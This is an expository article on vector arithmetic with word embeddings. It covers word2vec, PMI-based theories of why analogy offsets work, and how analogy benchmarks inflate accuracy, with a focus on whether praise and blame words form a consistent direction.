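# Vector arithmetic on word embeddings: what analogy offsets capture about good and bad, and where they fail

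## What are word vectors, and what does subtracting one from another do?

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. Software computes the numbers from a large collection of text, called a corpus, by tracking which words appear near each other. Every word's list has the same length, so two words can be added, subtracted, or compared for similarity. In the best-known example, from 2013, subtracting *man* from *king* and adding *woman* gives a result whose nearest word is *queen*, provided the search excludes the three input words.

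Researchers have since used the same subtraction to study capitals and past tenses, stereotypes in historical texts, and the internal states of language models. Words of praise and blame are an awkward case because they combine description with judgment. *Thrifty* and *stingy* can describe the same habits with money, but *thrifty* is a compliment and *stingy* is an insult. If an embedding represents that difference as a direction, a program could make a word more disapproving without changing what it describes, or rank a whole vocabulary from approving to disapproving. Whether this works depends on what information remains after the subtraction, which depends on how the vectors were made.

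### From neighbouring words to numbers

In the 1950s, linguists including Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth noticed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, an observation known as the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate it in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, with *ongchoi*, a word English borrowed from Cantonese. A reader who doesn't know the word but reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice will guess that it is a leafy green, because *spinach* and *chard* appear in similar contexts.

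The simplest way to turn company into numbers is to count it. Fix a window, say four words to either side, and for each word in the vocabulary count how often every other word falls inside it. The counts for one word form its vector, which is just an ordered list of numbers, though one can also picture it as an arrow from the origin to a point in space. Jurafsky and Martin give these counts from Wikipedia:

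| | near *pie* | near *data* | near *computer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cherry* | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| *digital* | 5 | 1683 | 1670 |
| *information* | 5 | 3982 | 3325 |

The usual measure of how alike two words are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Multiply the matching entries of the two vectors, add up the products (this sum is the dot product), and divide by the lengths of both vectors:

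cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Without the division, common words would look similar to nearly everything, because they have high counts with nearly everything. In the table, *digital* and *information* have a cosine of 0.996, while *cherry* and *information* have a cosine of 0.018.

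Cosine, then, measures how similar the contexts of two words are, which is close to how similar their meanings are but not the same. The nearest neighbours of a word also depend on the size of the window, the number of words on each side that count as context. With two words on each side, the nearest neighbours of *Hogwarts* are other fictional schools, such as *Sunnydale* from *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*. With five, they are *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy*, who are characters in the same story as Hogwarts, not schools.

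Raw count vectors have one entry for every word in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands, and most of the entries are zero. Modern embeddings are much shorter. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) proposed the designs behind word2vec, the software that made embeddings popular, and reported learning good vectors from a very large corpus in less than a day. In the variant that Jurafsky and Martin explain, every word starts with random numbers, which the program adjusts as it reads through the corpus. When it reaches "a tablespoon of apricot jam", it changes the vector for *apricot* slightly to raise its dot product with the vector for *jam* and lower its dot product with the vectors for a few words drawn at random, such as *Tolstoy*. This trains a classifier that calculates the probability that a word c really occurs near a word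 w as 1 / (1 + exp(−c · w)). After training, only the vectors are needed.

These vectors have between 50 and 1000 entries, and no single entry has a clear interpretation, so there is no longer a column for *pie*, nor is there one for goodness. If the vectors encode approval, it must be as a direction spread over many entries. The embeddings are also *static*, meaning that each word has one fixed vector for all its senses. The rodent and the computer accessory, for example, share the vector for *mouse*. Language models, by contrast, compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs.

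### Subtraction and the parallelogram

Subtracting one vector from another, entry by entry, gives an *offset*. Subtracting *digital* from *information* in the table above leaves 0 for *pie*, 2299 for *data* and 1655 for *computer*. The operation is useful because it removes whatever the two words have in common, as it does here for *pie*. But *information* has about twice the counts of *digital* near both *data* and *computer*, so most of what remains is a difference in frequency, which isn't part of either word's meaning. An offset contains every difference between the contexts in which two words appear, including differences that are irrelevant to the comparison.

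The idea that such a difference might represent a relation comes from psychology, forty years before word2vec. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) proposed that concepts are points in a space. In their model, "A is to B as C is to D" means that the step from A to B has the same length and direction as the step from C to D, so the four points form a parallelogram. Given the first three, the ideal answer lies at C + B − A, and the model predicts that people will choose the available concept closest to it. They introduced the model with eight kinship terms that they had placed by hand at the corners of a cube, which guaranteed that the analogy "*son* is to *daughter* as *uncle* is to *aunt*" would hold.

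For a real test, Rumelhart and Abrahamson needed a space they had not built for the purpose. The psychologist Nancy Henley had asked people to rate how different 30 mammals were, pair by pair, and a scaling program had turned the ratings into positions in three dimensions, roughly size, ferocity and humanness. Rumelhart and Abrahamson gave 35 students 30 problems such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", each with four animals to rank. The students' first choice was the animal nearest the ideal point 70.9% of the time, and the farthest animal less than 5% of the time. In a later experiment, they taught students invented animals purely by analogy, including a "bof", whose intended place was between elephant and camel. When the students rated how much a bof differed from each of the 30 real mammals, the ratings correlated at 0.95 with the distances in the space.

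This is good evidence that the parallelogram captures something about how people compare animals, but weaker evidence about words in general. The space came from human judgements of difference, not from text. The students also picked from four options that the experimenters had placed at graded distances from the ideal point, which is much easier than picking one word out of a whole vocabulary.

Few psychologists followed up on the model until embeddings renewed interest in it. In *Parallelograms revisited* (2020), Peterson, Chen and Griffiths tested it on a large set of analogies that people had completed in their own words. The parallelogram was fairly good at predicting the most popular answer, but a cruder rule, based only on how close the words are to each other and not on the relation between them, better predicted the full spread of answers. This could mean that the parallelogram is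 a bad model of relations, or that people are often bad at producing analogies. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues argue for the second explanation in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026). They gave the same 846 problems to six language models and had people rate the completions. Raters preferred the completions from five of the six models to the human ones, and the models' answers also fitted parallelograms better in a separate embedding space. They conclude that the parallelogram describes the analogies people recognise as good better than the ones they produce. That is a reasonable reading, but the study covers relations such as part and whole or cause and effect, so it doesn't show whether praise and blame behave the same way.

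### What the 2013 paper tested

In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig brought the parallelogram into language technology. They took embeddings from a recurrent neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. They found that the offset from *apple* to *apples* is close to the offset from *car* to *cars*, even though the network had not been trained on analogies.

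Their main test set had 8000 questions, and every one of them was about grammatical form: *good* is to *best* as *smart* is to *smartest*, *work* is to *worked* as *accept* is to *accepted*, *dog* is to *dog's* as *cat* is to *cat's*. To answer, the program computed the ideal point and returned the word with the highest cosine to it. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, named this procedure 3CosAdd, and the name has stuck. For a question "a is to a\* as b is to what?", the rule is:

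return the word x, other than a, a\* and b, that maximises cos(x, b + a\* − a)

In the famous example a is *man*, a\* is *woman*, and b, the start word, is *king*. The target word is *queen*.

Levy and Goldberg also showed that the formula is less mysterious than it looks. If all the vectors have length 1, 3CosAdd ranks candidates in exactly the same order as

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a\*)

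because the only thing missing from the second expression is a division by the length of b + a\* − a, and that length is the same for every candidate. So *queen* wins by being like *king*, like *woman* and unlike *man*. A statement about a relation between pairs of words has turned into a sum of three ordinary similarities.

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig tested meaning as well as grammar, using 79 semantic relations, but the semantic task was to rank word pairs from a list by how well they fitted a relation. Levy and Goldberg learned by writing to them that they used a different procedure for this task, one that compares only the directions of the offsets and ignores where the words lie. With word2vec vectors that Levy and Goldberg trained on Wikipedia, comparing directions scored 44.8% on the ranking task, against 38.5% for 3CosAdd. On the 8000 grammatical questions, where the answer could be any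 word in the vocabulary, 3CosAdd got 54.0% right and comparing directions got 9.3%. Levy and Goldberg explain that direction alone leads from *king* to feminine words that need not be royal, so finding a royal one also requires closeness to *king*.

The test behind the slogan was therefore mostly a test of word endings. The larger question set that came with word2vec added some meaning. Peterson and colleagues count nine syntactic relations in it and five semantic ones, which cover capitals (twice), currencies, the states that cities are in, and male and female terms such as *brother* and *sister*. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, point out that many such questions need little understanding. Given *try* and *trying*, anyone can turn the made-up verb *zoop* into *zooping* without knowing what it means, but no similar rule turns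 *thrifty* into *stingy*.

### Firm, obstinate, pig-headed

The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the classic example of that step. On the BBC radio programme *The Brains Trust*, in a broadcast that the quotation site WIST (2004) dates to 26 April 1948, he conjugated an "irregular verb": "I am firm, you are obstinate, he is a pig-headed fool." All three people refuse to change their minds, but the speaker's opinion of them changes. The device is now called emotive conjugation, or Russell conjugation.

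An *evaluative shift* here means a change in how far a word approves or disapproves while what it describes stays roughly the same. The magazine *New Statesman and Nation* ran a competition for more of Russell's verbs, and *Time* magazine reported 650 entries, with this among the winners: "I am sparkling; you are unusually talkative; he is drunk." This is a worse example of an evaluative shift than Russell's original, because being drunk is a different condition from being sparkling. Russell's own last step also changes the description a little, since *fool* adds a charge of stupidity that *obstinate* does not contain. Jurafsky and Martin give cleaner examples, pairing *innocent* with *naive* and contrasting *copy* and *replica* with *fake* and *forgery*.

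Suppose, now, that someone could build an embedding by hand, with one coordinate for firmness, one for thrift and one for evaluation:

| | firmness | thrift | evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *firm* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *pig-headed* | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| *thrifty* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *stingy* | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The offset from *firm* to *pig-headed* is (1, 0, −1) − (1, 0, 1) = (0, 0, −2). The firmness they share cancels, leaving only the shift toward disapproval. Adding this offset to *thrifty* gives (0, 1, 1) + (0, 0, −2) = (0, 1, −1), which is exactly the vector for *stingy*. Although the offset came from a pair of words about stubbornness, it changes the evaluation of a word about money and leaves the money component unchanged.

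Real embedding spaces are less tidy. *Pig-headed* is also more colloquial than *firm*, so a fourth coordinate for informality would be 1 for *pig-headed* and 0 for the other three words. The offset would then be (0, 0, −2, 1), and adding it to *thrifty* would give (0, 1, −1, 1), the position of a word that is both disapproving and informal. *Tight-fisted* might be there, and it would then be a closer match than *stingy*. Words can also have several senses. *Firm* can mean a company, which is probably its more common use in news text or an encyclopedia. A static embedding has one vector for both senses, so subtracting *firm* from *pig-headed* subtracts many associations with business along with the approval. Real embeddings have no labelled coordinates for informality or business, so one can't remove either effect by setting a coordinate to zero.

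### Three things to do with an offset

People use offsets in three ways that are easy to run together, and a failure looks different in each.

*Finding a word* is the analogy task, which adds the offset to a start word and checks whether the nearest word is the right one. Mistakes are easy to see, but their cause is hard to identify, because the answer depends on which other words lie nearby as well as on the offset. Levy and Goldberg give the question "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", for which 3CosAdd returns *Mosul*, an Iraqi city, instead of *Iraq*. *Iraq* is closer than *Mosul* to *England*, as it should be (a cosine of 0.153 against 0.130), but *Mosul* is so much closer to *Baghdad* (0.755 against 0.631) that this similarity decides the outcome. A search can also find the right word with little help from the offset.

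*Placing a word on a scale* means treating the offset as an axis and computing the word's position along it, its *projection*, with a dot product or a cosine. This needs no search. On the evaluation axis of the hand-built space, *firm* sits at 1 and *pig-headed* at −1, and *obstinate* would presumably fall in between. But the calculation returns a number for every word, even one like *carburettor*, to which the scale doesn't apply. And if the axis reflects informality as well as disapproval, slang will score as disapproving even when it isn't. The output doesn't reveal these errors, so one has to compare the positions with something outside the embedding, such as people's ratings of the words.

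*Moving a representation* means adding or subtracting an offset and using the altered vector directly, without turning it back into a word. Some researchers have tried to remove gender stereotypes from embeddings by transforming the space, which reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it, according to Jurafsky and Martin. Others add difference vectors to a language model's internal states while it generates text. The size of the offset matters here in a way it may not in a word search. Applying the hand-built offset to *thrifty* twice gives (0, 1, −3), which is far more hostile than any word in the table. A search would still return *stingy*, with a cosine of 0.89, so the overshoot would go unnoticed. A system that computes with the vector itself would get all of the extra hostility, plus anything else in the offset.

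## Why would the same difference between words recur across the vocabulary?

Word2vec learns only from which words occur near each other and isn't trained on analogies. If the offset from *man* to *woman* is still close to the offset from *king* to *queen*, the regularity must already exist in the text, and training must preserve it in the vectors. Researchers now have a fairly good explanation of how this happens. The explanation is exact only under conditions that real text approximately meets, but those conditions help predict which relations should produce consistent offsets.

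### What the dot products measure

The account begins with a measure of how strongly two words are associated, *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

P(w, c) is the probability that a pair of neighbouring words, drawn at random from the corpus, consists of w with c beside it. P(w) P(c) is what that probability would be if the two words occurred independently. A PMI of 0 therefore means that the words appear together as often as they would by chance. If they appear together four times as often as that, the PMI is log 4, or about 1.39, and if they appear together a quarter as often, it is about −1.39. We can also write PMI as log P(c | w) − log P(c), where P(c | w) is the probability that a neighbour of w is c.

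Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), showed that word2vec's dot products approximate PMI. Suppose that a word w and a context word c really occur together R times, and that the random draws used in training produce the same pair F times. The best that word2vec's classifier can do is to output the true share of real cases, R / (R + F). Its output is 1 / (1 + exp(−w · c)), which equals that share when exp(w · c) = R / F. If the program draws k random words for every real neighbour, F is k times the number of meetings that chance predicts, so taking logarithms gives

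w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

A table of PMI − log k would have a row for every word and a column for every context word. For the Wikipedia corpus that Levy and Goldberg used, it would have 189,533 rows and as many columns, or about 36 billion cells. Word2vec finds two much narrower tables, one of word vectors and one of context vectors, whose dot products approximate those cells. Writing a matrix as a product of smaller ones is called factorisation, so word2vec factorises the PMI table implicitly, without ever building it.

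The equation is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its best value independently of the others, which never happens in practice. With one random word per real neighbour, the training objective was 31.4% away from its optimum at 100 dimensions and 7.4% away at 1000. Frequent pairs count for more in training, so most of the inaccuracy falls on rare ones. Levy and Goldberg suspect that this weighting helps with analogies. On the grammatical questions from 2013, word2vec's best score was 62.7%, while vectors from a factorisation that gave every cell equal weight reached 44.8%.

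### From equal ratios to equal offsets

Suppose that being female changes a word's contexts in a fixed way: it makes *she* four times as likely nearby, makes *he* a quarter as likely, and doesn't affect *crown*. Here are some made-up figures, in occurrences per thousand neighbouring words:

| | near *she* | near *he* | near *crown* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *man* | 20 | 80 | 1 |
| *woman* | 80 | 20 | 1 |
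| *king* | 10 | 80 | 30 |
| *queen* | 40 | 20 | 30 |

Subtracting the raw figures gives (60, −60, 0) for *man* to *woman* and (30, −60, 0) for *king* to *queen*, which point in different directions. Subtracting their logarithms gives (1.39, −1.39, 0) for both pairs, because a logarithm turns multiplication by a fixed factor into addition of a fixed amount.

Suppose the attribute that distinguishes woman from man also distinguishes queen from king, and that in both pairs it multiplies the probability of each context word c by the same factor, r(c). Then P(c | woman) = r(c) P(c | man) and P(c | queen) = r(c) P(c | king).

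1. Taking logarithms, log P(c | woman) − log P(c | man) and log P(c | queen) − log P(c | king) both equal log r(c).
2. PMI subtracts the same log P(c) from each of these terms, and word2vec subtracts the same log k. Both cancel in the differences, so PMI(woman, c) − PMI(man, c) = PMI(queen, c) − PMI(king, c).
3. Replacing each PMI with its dot product gives c · (woman − man) = c · (queen − king), for every context word c.
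4. The difference between the two offsets therefore has a dot product of zero with every context vector. If the context vectors point in enough directions to span the space, only the zero vector has that property, so the two offsets are equal.

In principle, using P(c | w) also removes the effect of word frequency, which made up most of the raw-count offset between *digital* and *information*. A word that is twice as common as another but has the same mix of neighbours has the same values of P(c | w).

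Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning, who developed the embedding method GloVe, conjectured in 2014 that relations between words correspond to ratios of this kind. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst proved this for word2vec in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018). They showed that, if the factorisation is exact, offsets are equal if and only if the ratios match for every word in the vocabulary. If the ratios for *she* and *he* are the same in every pair but the ratio for *crown* varies, the relation doesn't have a single offset.

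Their main theorem gives a different condition, about how often the words in the analogy occur with each other. It uses a variant of PMI that they call csPMI:

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y)

Under their assumptions, the distance between two words' vectors depends only on their csPMI, and the higher the csPMI, the closer the vectors. A parallelogram needs opposite sides of equal length and four corners in one plane. So *king* and *queen* must have the same csPMI as *man* and *woman*, *king* and *man* the same as *queen* and *woman*, and the four words must also satisfy a condition that puts their vectors in one plane.

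Data from Wikipedia gives this some support. Across 14 relations from the word2vec question set, vector arithmetic tended to be less accurate when csPMI varied more among a relation's pairs (a correlation of −0.70). Accuracy was 95.4% for the capitals of common countries and 9.2% for currencies. A country and its capital in that set co-occur a median of 3436.5 times, while a country and its currency co-occur a median of 19 times, so small chance variations in the corpus can distort the statistics for currencies. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute other failures to words with several senses. For example, "*open* is to *closed* as *high* is to *low*" is a reasonable analogy, but all four words have several senses.

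The theorem predicts a perfect linear relationship between csPMI and the squared distance between word vectors, but in actual vectors the correlation has a magnitude of about 0.50. The proof also assumes that each word's context vector is a rescaled copy of its word vector. In *Analogies Explained*, Allen and Hospedales (2019) object to a similar assumption in other work because it would give the PMI table a mathematical property that tables from typical corpora lack.

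### Do analogies work because of paraphrases?

Matching ratios describe word counts, and their connection to the meaning of "*man* is to *king* as *woman* is to *queen*" isn't obvious. Allen and Hospedales tried to explain the connection using the idea of a paraphrase. In their sense, a word paraphrases a set of words if it has the same neighbours as the set's members have when they occur together. *King* paraphrases {*man*, *royal*} if the text around *king* resembles the text around places where *man* and *royal* appear together. We can then think of *royal* as the context that turns *man* into *king*.

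An analogy needs a paraphrase between two sets, {*man*, *queen*} and {*woman*, *king*}. Allen and Hospedales show that

queen = king − man + woman + paraphrase error + dependence error

The paraphrase error compares the word sets {*woman*, *king*} and {*queen*, *man*}. Before conversion into the embedding space, it has one entry for each context word c, log [ P(c | queen, man) / P(c | woman, king) ]. The error is zero if every context word is equally likely to appear near either set. The dependence error arises because words within a set may occur together more or less often than chance predicts, both overall and near particular context words. The terms for the two sets have opposite signs, so they cancel if the dependence between *woman* and *king* is about the same as that between *man* and *queen*. The log k from word2vec's training also cancels, since each set has two words. It would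 not cancel in a sum such as *man* + *royal*, which should make such sums less accurate.

The equation holds for the PMI vectors of any four words, however unrelated, because the error terms account for any remaining difference. The explanation therefore also requires the paraphrase error to be small for good analogies. Fournier and Dunbar (2021) tested this in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, using a large set of standard analogies and text8, a corpus of 100 million characters from Wikipedia.

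Fournier and Dunbar first found that they could not calculate most of the errors, because only 16% of the word sets they needed, such as {*king*, *woman*}, ever occurred together within a context window of five words. Yet vectors trained on the same corpus with the same window solved analogies about as well as expected. For the sets that did occur, they ranked about 100 million possible word pairs by how well they paraphrased the first set. If paraphrase explained why the vectors solve analogies, {*man*, *queen*} should have ranked near the top for {*king*, *woman*}, but the correct pairs typically ranked in the millions.

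Allen and Hospedales restricted their theory to corpora large enough for all the relevant words to occur together, and text8 is small, so estimates from it are rough. A larger corpus might reduce the paraphrase errors, but that wouldn't explain how vectors trained on text8 solved analogies when the corpus contained so few of the required combinations. The algebra still holds, but the claim that analogies succeed because of paraphrases looks wrong, at least in this form. Whatever produces the regularity must be easier to find in a small corpus than four particular words in the right combinations.

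### Words built from attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, propose a better candidate: attributes that many words share. In their model, a word is nothing but a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or masculine, royal or not royal, noun or adjective. With d attributes there are 2^d possible words, and at first the model includes them all. How often two words i and j occur together depends on their attributes, one at a time:

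P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × (factor for attribute 1) × ... × (factor for attribute d)

In the simplest case, where half the words have each value of an attribute, its factor is 1 + s if the two words agree on it and 1 − s if they differ. The number s, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the attribute affects which words occur near each other. If s is 0.5 for gender and 0.2 for royalty, and we ignore other attributes, *queen* occurs near *duchess* 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 times as often as chance predicts, and near *duke* 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 times as often. Changing a feminine word, royal or not, into its masculine counterpart divides its probability of occurring near any other feminine word by three. This is the condition in the four-step derivation, and here it follows from the assumption that attributes act independently.

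Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term for each attribute. A model with eight attributes has 256 words and a PMI table of 65,536 cells, but the table is built from at most nine independent patterns. Each word's vector is a common starting point plus or minus one fixed step per attribute, so changing a word's gender from male to female always adds the same offset. This space resembles the hand-built one in which *firm* turned into *pig-headed*, except that the directions here come from co-occurrence.

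Real embeddings keep only some of the patterns in the table. These patterns, called eigenvectors, each assign a number to every word in the vocabulary, and they can be ranked by how much of the table they account for. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) solved the training equations for a close approximation to word2vec and found that this approximation learns the patterns one at a time. An embedding with K dimensions ends up with roughly the top K patterns in that ranking.

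This lets Korchinski and colleagues explain four observations about real embeddings.

The first is that analogies work with only the largest patterns, even in a table of co-occurrence ratios without logarithms. In the model, if attributes have weak effects of similar size, then after a constant pattern, the largest patterns each correspond to a single attribute. Patterns for combinations, such as being both royal and feminine, are much smaller because their size depends on the product of two small strengths.

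Accuracy also rises with the number of embedding dimensions, then levels off. In the model, each added dimension can bring in another attribute until all d are present. After that, further dimensions don't improve accuracy.

Taking logarithms of the ratios improves the results further. Without them, a combination of two strong attributes can rank above a weak single attribute, so adding dimensions brings in combinations that distort the parallelograms. Taking logarithms removes these combinations and makes analogies in the noiseless model exact, however much the attributes differ in strength. Korchinski and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and the 19,544 questions of the word2vec set, and found that vectors from the logarithmic table did better than vectors from the plain ratios.

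In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) tested whether an analogy depends on its own word pairs, such as *king* and *queen*, occurring together. The analogies persisted after sentences containing both words of a pair were removed from the training text. Chiang and colleagues concluded that a relation's own co-occurrences are not the main source of the regularity.

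The attribute model explains why erasing the co-occurrences of all the gender pairs does little damage. With 12 attributes there are 4096 words, so each row of the table has 4096 cells, and the erasure blanks only one of them. Everything else that marks *queen* as feminine, such as how often it occurs near *she*, *mother* or *duchess*, remains. The damage grows with the square root of the number of words, while the attribute patterns grow with the number itself. For 4096 words, that is about 64 against 4096, ignoring constant factors. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the removal on Wikipedia's co-occurrence table and found very little loss of accuracy, although at high dimensions the added noise eventually does harm.

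That result seems to conflict with the csPMI theorem, which is about exactly the co-occurrences that Chiang and colleagues removed. The conflict probably arises because the theorem assumes an exact factorisation, in which every cell of the matrix affects the vectors. A few hundred dimensions can't reproduce billions of cells individually, so the vectors mostly reflect patterns that thousands of cells share. This may also help explain why the paraphrase account did badly, since it too depends on rare combinations of particular words.

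Language has no word for most combinations of attributes, so Korchinski and colleagues deleted 85% of the words at random from a model with 12 attributes, which removes more than 97% of the table, and added noise to the rest. Analogies still worked very well once the embedding had at least as many dimensions as there were attributes. Random deletion is an easy test, though, because the gaps in a real vocabulary are unlikely to be random. They also acknowledge that their model leaves out words with several meanings, such as *bank*, and attributes that form hierarchies. Real attributes also act less independently than those in the model, since the offsets of real word pairs are only weakly parallel, whereas the noiseless model makes them identical.

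### When the steps curve

A yes-or-no attribute has two values, so there is only one step between them. Months, years and places have more values, which raises the question of whether successive steps go in the same direction. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to such attributes in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They found that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends mainly on the interval between them. *January* and *February*, for example, occur together about as often by this measure as *July* and *August*, because both pairs are one month apart. The researchers call this translation symmetry, because shifting both words along the calendar by the same amount leaves this frequency about the same.

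When co-occurrence depends only on distance around a cycle, the largest patterns in the co-occurrence table are a cosine and a sine of position on the cycle. Together they place the months on a circle, so the offset from one month to the next changes direction through the year. Years don't repeat, so they form an open curve. Smaller, higher-frequency waves add ripples to both shapes. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal representations of large language models.

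When the months are arranged in a circle, "one month later" is a different vector at every point. The step from *January* to *February* is at right angles to the step from *April* to *May* and directly opposite to the step from *July* to *August*. Adding the January offset to *July* would land near *June*, so 3CosAdd would get the analogy wrong even though the relation is the same for every pair of consecutive months.

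Curvature is less of a problem for scales. Karkada and colleagues show that a weighted sum of an embedding's coordinates can recover the numerical year from a year's vector, with greater accuracy as more of the waves are available. So an attribute can be read along a straight axis even though equal steps in the attribute aren't equal offsets.

The circle of months is also a collective effect, like the gender direction. Karkada and colleagues erased every co-occurrence of one month with another from a Wikipedia table with 25,000 words, and embeddings with 1000 dimensions still placed the months (excluding *May*) in order around a circle. Seasonal words make this possible, since *ski* occurs more with *December* than with *August*, and *beach* does the reverse. The words from *one* to *seventeen*, which have no season, could not restore the circle. Hierarchies may also have a characteristic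 shape. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the approach to taxonomies, and the largest patterns in word2vec vectors for a taxonomy of organisms had the form its theory predicted.

### What blame would have to do

Applying this to praise and blame is an inference from the theory, not a finding of these papers. The four-step derivation applies to any attribute, so disapproval can replace gender. *Pig-headed* minus *firm* equals *stingy* minus *thrifty* only if the change from approval to disapproval multiplies the probability of each context word by the same factor for thrift as for firmness.

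For some context words this seems plausible. *Admire* should become less likely in both cases, and *too* more likely. Other context words probably belong to one trait only. People who call someone pig-headed are often complaining that the person refuses to do something, while people who call someone stingy may be complaining about tips. Here are some invented factors:

| Context word | *firm* → *pig-headed* | *thrifty* → *stingy* |
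|---|---|---|
| *too* | × 3 | × 3 |
| *admire* | × 1/4 | × 1/4 |
| *refuses* | × 5 | × 1 |
| *tips* | × 1 | × 6 |

If *too* and *admire* were the only context words, the logarithms of the two columns would be identical and their cosine would be 1. Adding one context word specific to each trait lowers the cosine to 0.52. The shared part of the change stays the same, but the offset from *firm* to *pig-headed* now also includes something about refusing.

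The work on attributes gives some grounds for optimism. *Thrifty* and *stingy* need not appear in the same sentences, just as *king* and *queen* need not. An embedding should contain some general evaluative direction if a large part of the vocabulary carries approval or disapproval and those words tend to appear near one another. Words such as *admirable*, *generous*, *shameful* and *petty* make this plausible. But the direction may account for only a small part of any one offset if evaluation affects which words appear near a given word less than topic does.

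The theory gives less reason to expect the same step for every pair, because the attribute model requires evaluation to be independent of description, and it may not be. When people blame someone for being too careful with money, they may write about different situations, victims and consequences than when they blame someone for being too sure of their opinions. Evaluation also comes in degrees. *Firm*, *obstinate* and *pig-headed* form a series, and if words of similar valence attract each other as nearby years do, the series could follow a curve. The step from *firm* to *obstinate* would then point in a somewhat different direction from the step from *obstinate* to *pig-headed*, even with the trait held fixed.

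## How much of the success of king − man + woman is produced by the test?

In theory, the offsets from words of praise to words of blame should be only partly parallel. Analogy accuracy doesn't reliably show how parallel real offsets are, because 3CosAdd can return the right word even when the offsets have very little in common. Some of its accuracy comes from a rule about which answers count, and some from the right answer already being close to the start word before the offset is added.

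### The answers that the search leaves out

In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) tested how much 3CosAdd depends on excluding the three input words from the possible answers. The test allowed those words, using word2vec vectors and the 14 relations of the word2vec question set. The nearest word to b + a\* − a was the start word b in 93% of cases and a\* in another 5%. For example, given the question "*debug* is to *debugging* as *scream* is to what?", the program would nearly always answer *scream*.

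A rule that removes the nearest word can't be evidence that the geometry of the vectors leads from *scream* to *screaming*, which was the claim under test. Linzen acknowledges a reasonable defence of the rule, that a person who understood the question wouldn't answer *scream* either. But in that case the programmer supplies the knowledge that *scream* is a bad answer.

Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, tested 300-dimensional GloVe vectors with and without the rule that excludes input words as answers. Accuracy on the word2vec questions was 71.85% with the rule and 19.42% without it. When the program returned an input word, it was the start word 99% of the time.

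The word2vec questions are also fairly easy. More than half of the semantic ones ask about capitals and countries. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a harder and more balanced set, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, in four groups of ten relations:

| Group | Examples |
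|---|---|
| Inflectional morphology | *student* : *students*, *follow* : *followed* |
| Derivational morphology | *same* : *sameness*, *create* : *recreate* |
| Encyclopedic semantics | *Athens* : *Greece*, *fox* : *den*, *blood* : *red* |
| Lexicographic semantics | *sofa* : *couch*, *clean* : *dirty*, *car* : *engine* |

GloVe vectors that scored 80.4% on the word2vec questions scored 28.5% on BATS.

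Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found that GloVe's accuracy on BATS also fell, from 26.1% to 6.0%, when the input words were allowed as answers. But the share of questions with the right answer among the three nearest words fell only from 38.8% to 34.0%. So the target is often quite near the point that the arithmetic reaches, but one or two of the input words are nearer.

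Excluding the question's own words from the possible answers also sometimes rules out the right answer. The answer to "*snow* is to *white* as *sugar* is to what?" is *white*, which the search can't return. It also can't return *doctor* for "*man* is to *doctor* as *woman* is to what?", which matters a great deal for studies of bias.

### Finding the answer without the offset

If the target so often ranks just behind the start word, a program might find it without the offset. Linzen tested this with several baselines that kept the exclusion rule but left out some or all of the arithmetic. The simplest ignored the example pair, returned the nearest neighbour of the start word, and answered 70% of the plural questions correctly. Another subtracted the offset where 3CosAdd adds it, and still got 45% of them right. So the plural questions largely test whether *bananas* is close to *banana*.

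Plurals are an extreme case, and over the whole question set the offset did make a difference. Linzen compared vectors trained with different context windows:

| Words on each side | 3CosAdd | Nearest to b + a\* | Nearest to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 | 58% | 32% | 25% |

The middle baseline uses the second word of the example pair but never subtracts the first, so it has no offset. It reaches more than half the accuracy of 3CosAdd with the wider windows, but less than a quarter with the narrowest. The narrowest-window vectors therefore gave the best evidence for consistent offsets, even though their overall score was the lowest.

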